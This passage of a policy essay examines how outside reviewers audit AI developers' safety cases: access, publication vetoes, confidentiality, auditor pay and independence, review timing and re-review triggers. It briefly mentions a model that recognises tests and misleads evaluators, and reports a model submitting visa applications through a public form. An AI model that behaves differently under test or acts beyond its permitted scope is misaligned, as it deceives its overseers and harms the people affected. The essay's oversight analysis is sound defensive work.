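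The most important claim in many AI safety cases is that tests show how the model really behaves, and access to the company only partly helps reviewers check it. At the fourth level, an auditor could be sure that the developer was honest and still be wrong about the model, because a model that recognises tests could mislead them both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, which should help. But a high assurance level measures confidence in the company, and readers could easily mistake it for equal confidence in the model.

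A developer may fear that a reviewer with more access will leak its secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. The on-site option is better for a claim that the safety case depends on. METR found the faults in Anthropic's staff survey only when it saw the questions. Anthropic's summary had left out those details, and an automatic summary might have done the same.

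### Confidentiality, vetoes, payment and scope

Outside reviewers of AI usually work under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

METR has disclosed one such term, a developer's right to veto publication of METR's review. Suppose reviewers complete ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and developers block half of the critical ones. Six of the eight published reviews are then favourable, which is 75% instead of 60%. Even an unused veto can matter, because it gives a reviewer who wants to publish a reason to soften the wording. METR has published criticisms despite the veto, but readers can't tell from them what a reviewer not subject to a veto would have written.

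An easy partial remedy is for the reviewer and developer to announce the review on the day it starts, with its scope and expected date, so that readers will notice if nothing appears. Disclosing the veto, as METR did, is also much better than leaving readers to guess. A stronger contract would let the developer correct factual errors and redact agreed kinds of secret, but not block the verdict.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with because there are often good reasons for it. METR could state its main conclusions in its November review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. A regulator with both versions could at least check whether the redactions changed the impression the evidence gives.

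Offshore operators choose and pay their own verifiers, which is a familiar problem. Under the White House accord, each AI company will also hire its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that depend less on the audited company. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but these safeguards would restrict their own employers.

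Government testers don't depend on clients, but they can lack a check on their own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because their government contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. The deciding agencies would keep the final say. The Federation admits that adding an assessor would take time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff. However, a one-week handover would use almost a quarter of a 30-day window.

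The scope of a review may matter more than the auditor's pay. An auditor who can test any claim is more useful, even if well paid, than an unpaid one whom the developer has confined to a single chapter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as problems emerge, which would let them follow a weakness as Dallas recommends. The contract should allow this from the start, because a developer two weeks from a release has little reason to agree to it later.

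### Ways to save time and what they cost

**The developer and reviewer should agree on the structure of the argument before the model is finished.** A developer usually knows months ahead whether it will argue that a model is incapable, well guarded or unlikely to misbehave. While the model is still in training, the reviewer could redraw that argument, identify the claims it most depends on and settle what evidence would be enough. In a two-week review by two people, this would free three or four of the 20 person-days for testing.

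METR's experience suggests that the saving could be larger. METR spent about ten weeks reviewing Anthropic's pilot sabotage report but only two reviewing the first version of the similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in staffing or report quality might explain some of this, but METR also already knew the form of the argument by the second review.

A reviewer who helps to shape an argument may become reluctant to attack it. It would help if someone who took no part in the early discussions wrote the counter-case. The reviewer should also agree only on the structure and the evidence needed, without revealing which claims they will check in depth. If the finished model has an unexpected ability, the agreed structure may no longer fit, and both sides have to be willing to drop it.

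**Reviewers can examine only what has changed**, as offshore regulators do with revised safety cases. This works well when the change has clear limits, such as a new pump or a filter added to an otherwise identical AI model. But further training can alter many abilities at once, and nobody can list them in advance.

A reviewer could carry over claims about the company, such as who watches the monitoring alerts, from one release to the next and retest claims about the model. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of doing this for too long, since small changes can add up to a different system. A full review of perhaps every third or fourth release would limit this risk.

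**Reviewers should return an inadequate case early.** British offshore regulators can send a hopeless submission back within about two weeks. An AI reviewer could do so in a day if the case doesn't define the harm, identify the model version or explain why the evidence supports the top claim. This saves a lot of work if the developer has to wait for a second review, but otherwise the developer may release the model unreviewed, so the return has no consequence for the developer. A reviewer that can't delay a release should check the draft well before the release date and have the right to announce that it returned the case.

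**Reviewers should limit the rounds of questions.** Two rounds with at least 30 days for each answer, as NOPSEMA allows, would take at least 60 days, twice as long as the American window. A developer could reasonably answer questions about last month's tests within two working days.

But the number of rounds of questions should depend on the claim. Anthropic found that its first answer about training pressure might be wrong only after METR asked a follow-up question. With a limit of one round, METR would have been left with that answer on a central matter. A reviewer could allow one round for minor claims and keep asking about the claims the safety case depends on most until the deadline. NOPSEMA's limit also puts pressure on the operator, because NOPSEMA rejects a case that remains in doubt. If a developer can release anyway, a limit mostly helps a developer that would prefer not to answer.

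**Developers and reviewers would benefit from using common tools.** Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source software for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A reviewer who receives logs in a familiar format can start reading them on the first day instead of learning the developer's system. But a fault in a shared tool could affect the developer's test and the reviewer's rerun in the same way.

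**Reviewers should decide in advance what will trigger a new review.** Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition fails. METR made a modest commitment of this kind when it promised a further review if Anthropic's public report included unexpected changes that materially affected METR's opinions.

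For the claim that a model can't help a novice break into a network, the conditions might specify the model version, its tools and the highest score that experts consider safe. A new version, a tool that lets the model run code, or a higher score would reopen the claim. If the developer changes the model's tools every week, a strict list would trigger more reviews than anyone could carry out, so the reviewer should list only changes that could overturn a claim the safety case depends on.

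Serious incidents are an obvious trigger, but only if somebody reports them. In October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May. The White House's AI task force then called on companies to disclose and remedy security incidents, and described this as an obligation. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force's statement specified no penalty for companies that fail to comply. A reviewer who depended on such disclosures would have heard about the May application roughly five months late. It would be better for the contract to require the developer to notify the reviewer directly within a few days of finding an incident.

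### Whether industrial practice transfers to AI

There are serious arguments against borrowing from nuclear and offshore regulators. An offshore platform stays in place for decades and its operator revises the safety case every five years, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before reviewers finish assessing it. If a company releases a model every two months and each review takes seven weeks, the reviewer has about a week and a half between reviews. Nuclear inspectors also draw on long experience of similar reactors when they set out what they expect to find. Finally, much of an industrial regulator's influence comes from its power to refuse approval.

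Regulators developed sampling because they never had enough time. Dallas advises inspectors who are short of time to take fewer samples but examine each one just as deeply, which makes as much sense with ten days as with three months. Most of the method doesn't require legal powers either. A reviewer can list expectations, redraw the argument and trace a claim to its underlying records if the developer will share them. METR did much of this under voluntary agreements and found real faults.

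This reply is convincing about how to choose and test claims but much weaker about what happens next. NOPSEMA's preference for rejecting a doubtful case, its limit on questions and Britain's early return of poor submissions all depend on the operator having to wait for a decision. If the developer doesn't have to wait, a reviewer who copies these rules will get the paperwork of industrial regulation but little of its effect. METR's reviews led Anthropic to correct its documents, but none of them delayed a model's release.

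The speed of AI development is probably the easier problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest using periodic deep assessments for slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, and event-triggered reviews and automated monitoring for what changes quickly. Suppose six of a safety case's ten most important claims concern the company and four concern the model. A reviewer who tests the company claims between releases can spend nearly all of a two-week window on the model claims, with perhaps a day to check whether anything has changed in the other six.

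The lack of power is harder to work around, and only governments can fully solve it. Until they do, a reviewer's best substitute is to secure, before the work starts, the right to publish a short statement on the day of release. The statement would list the claims the reviewer tested, those still open and any documents the developer refused to provide. The developer could still release the model, but customers and regulators would know it did so before the review was finished.
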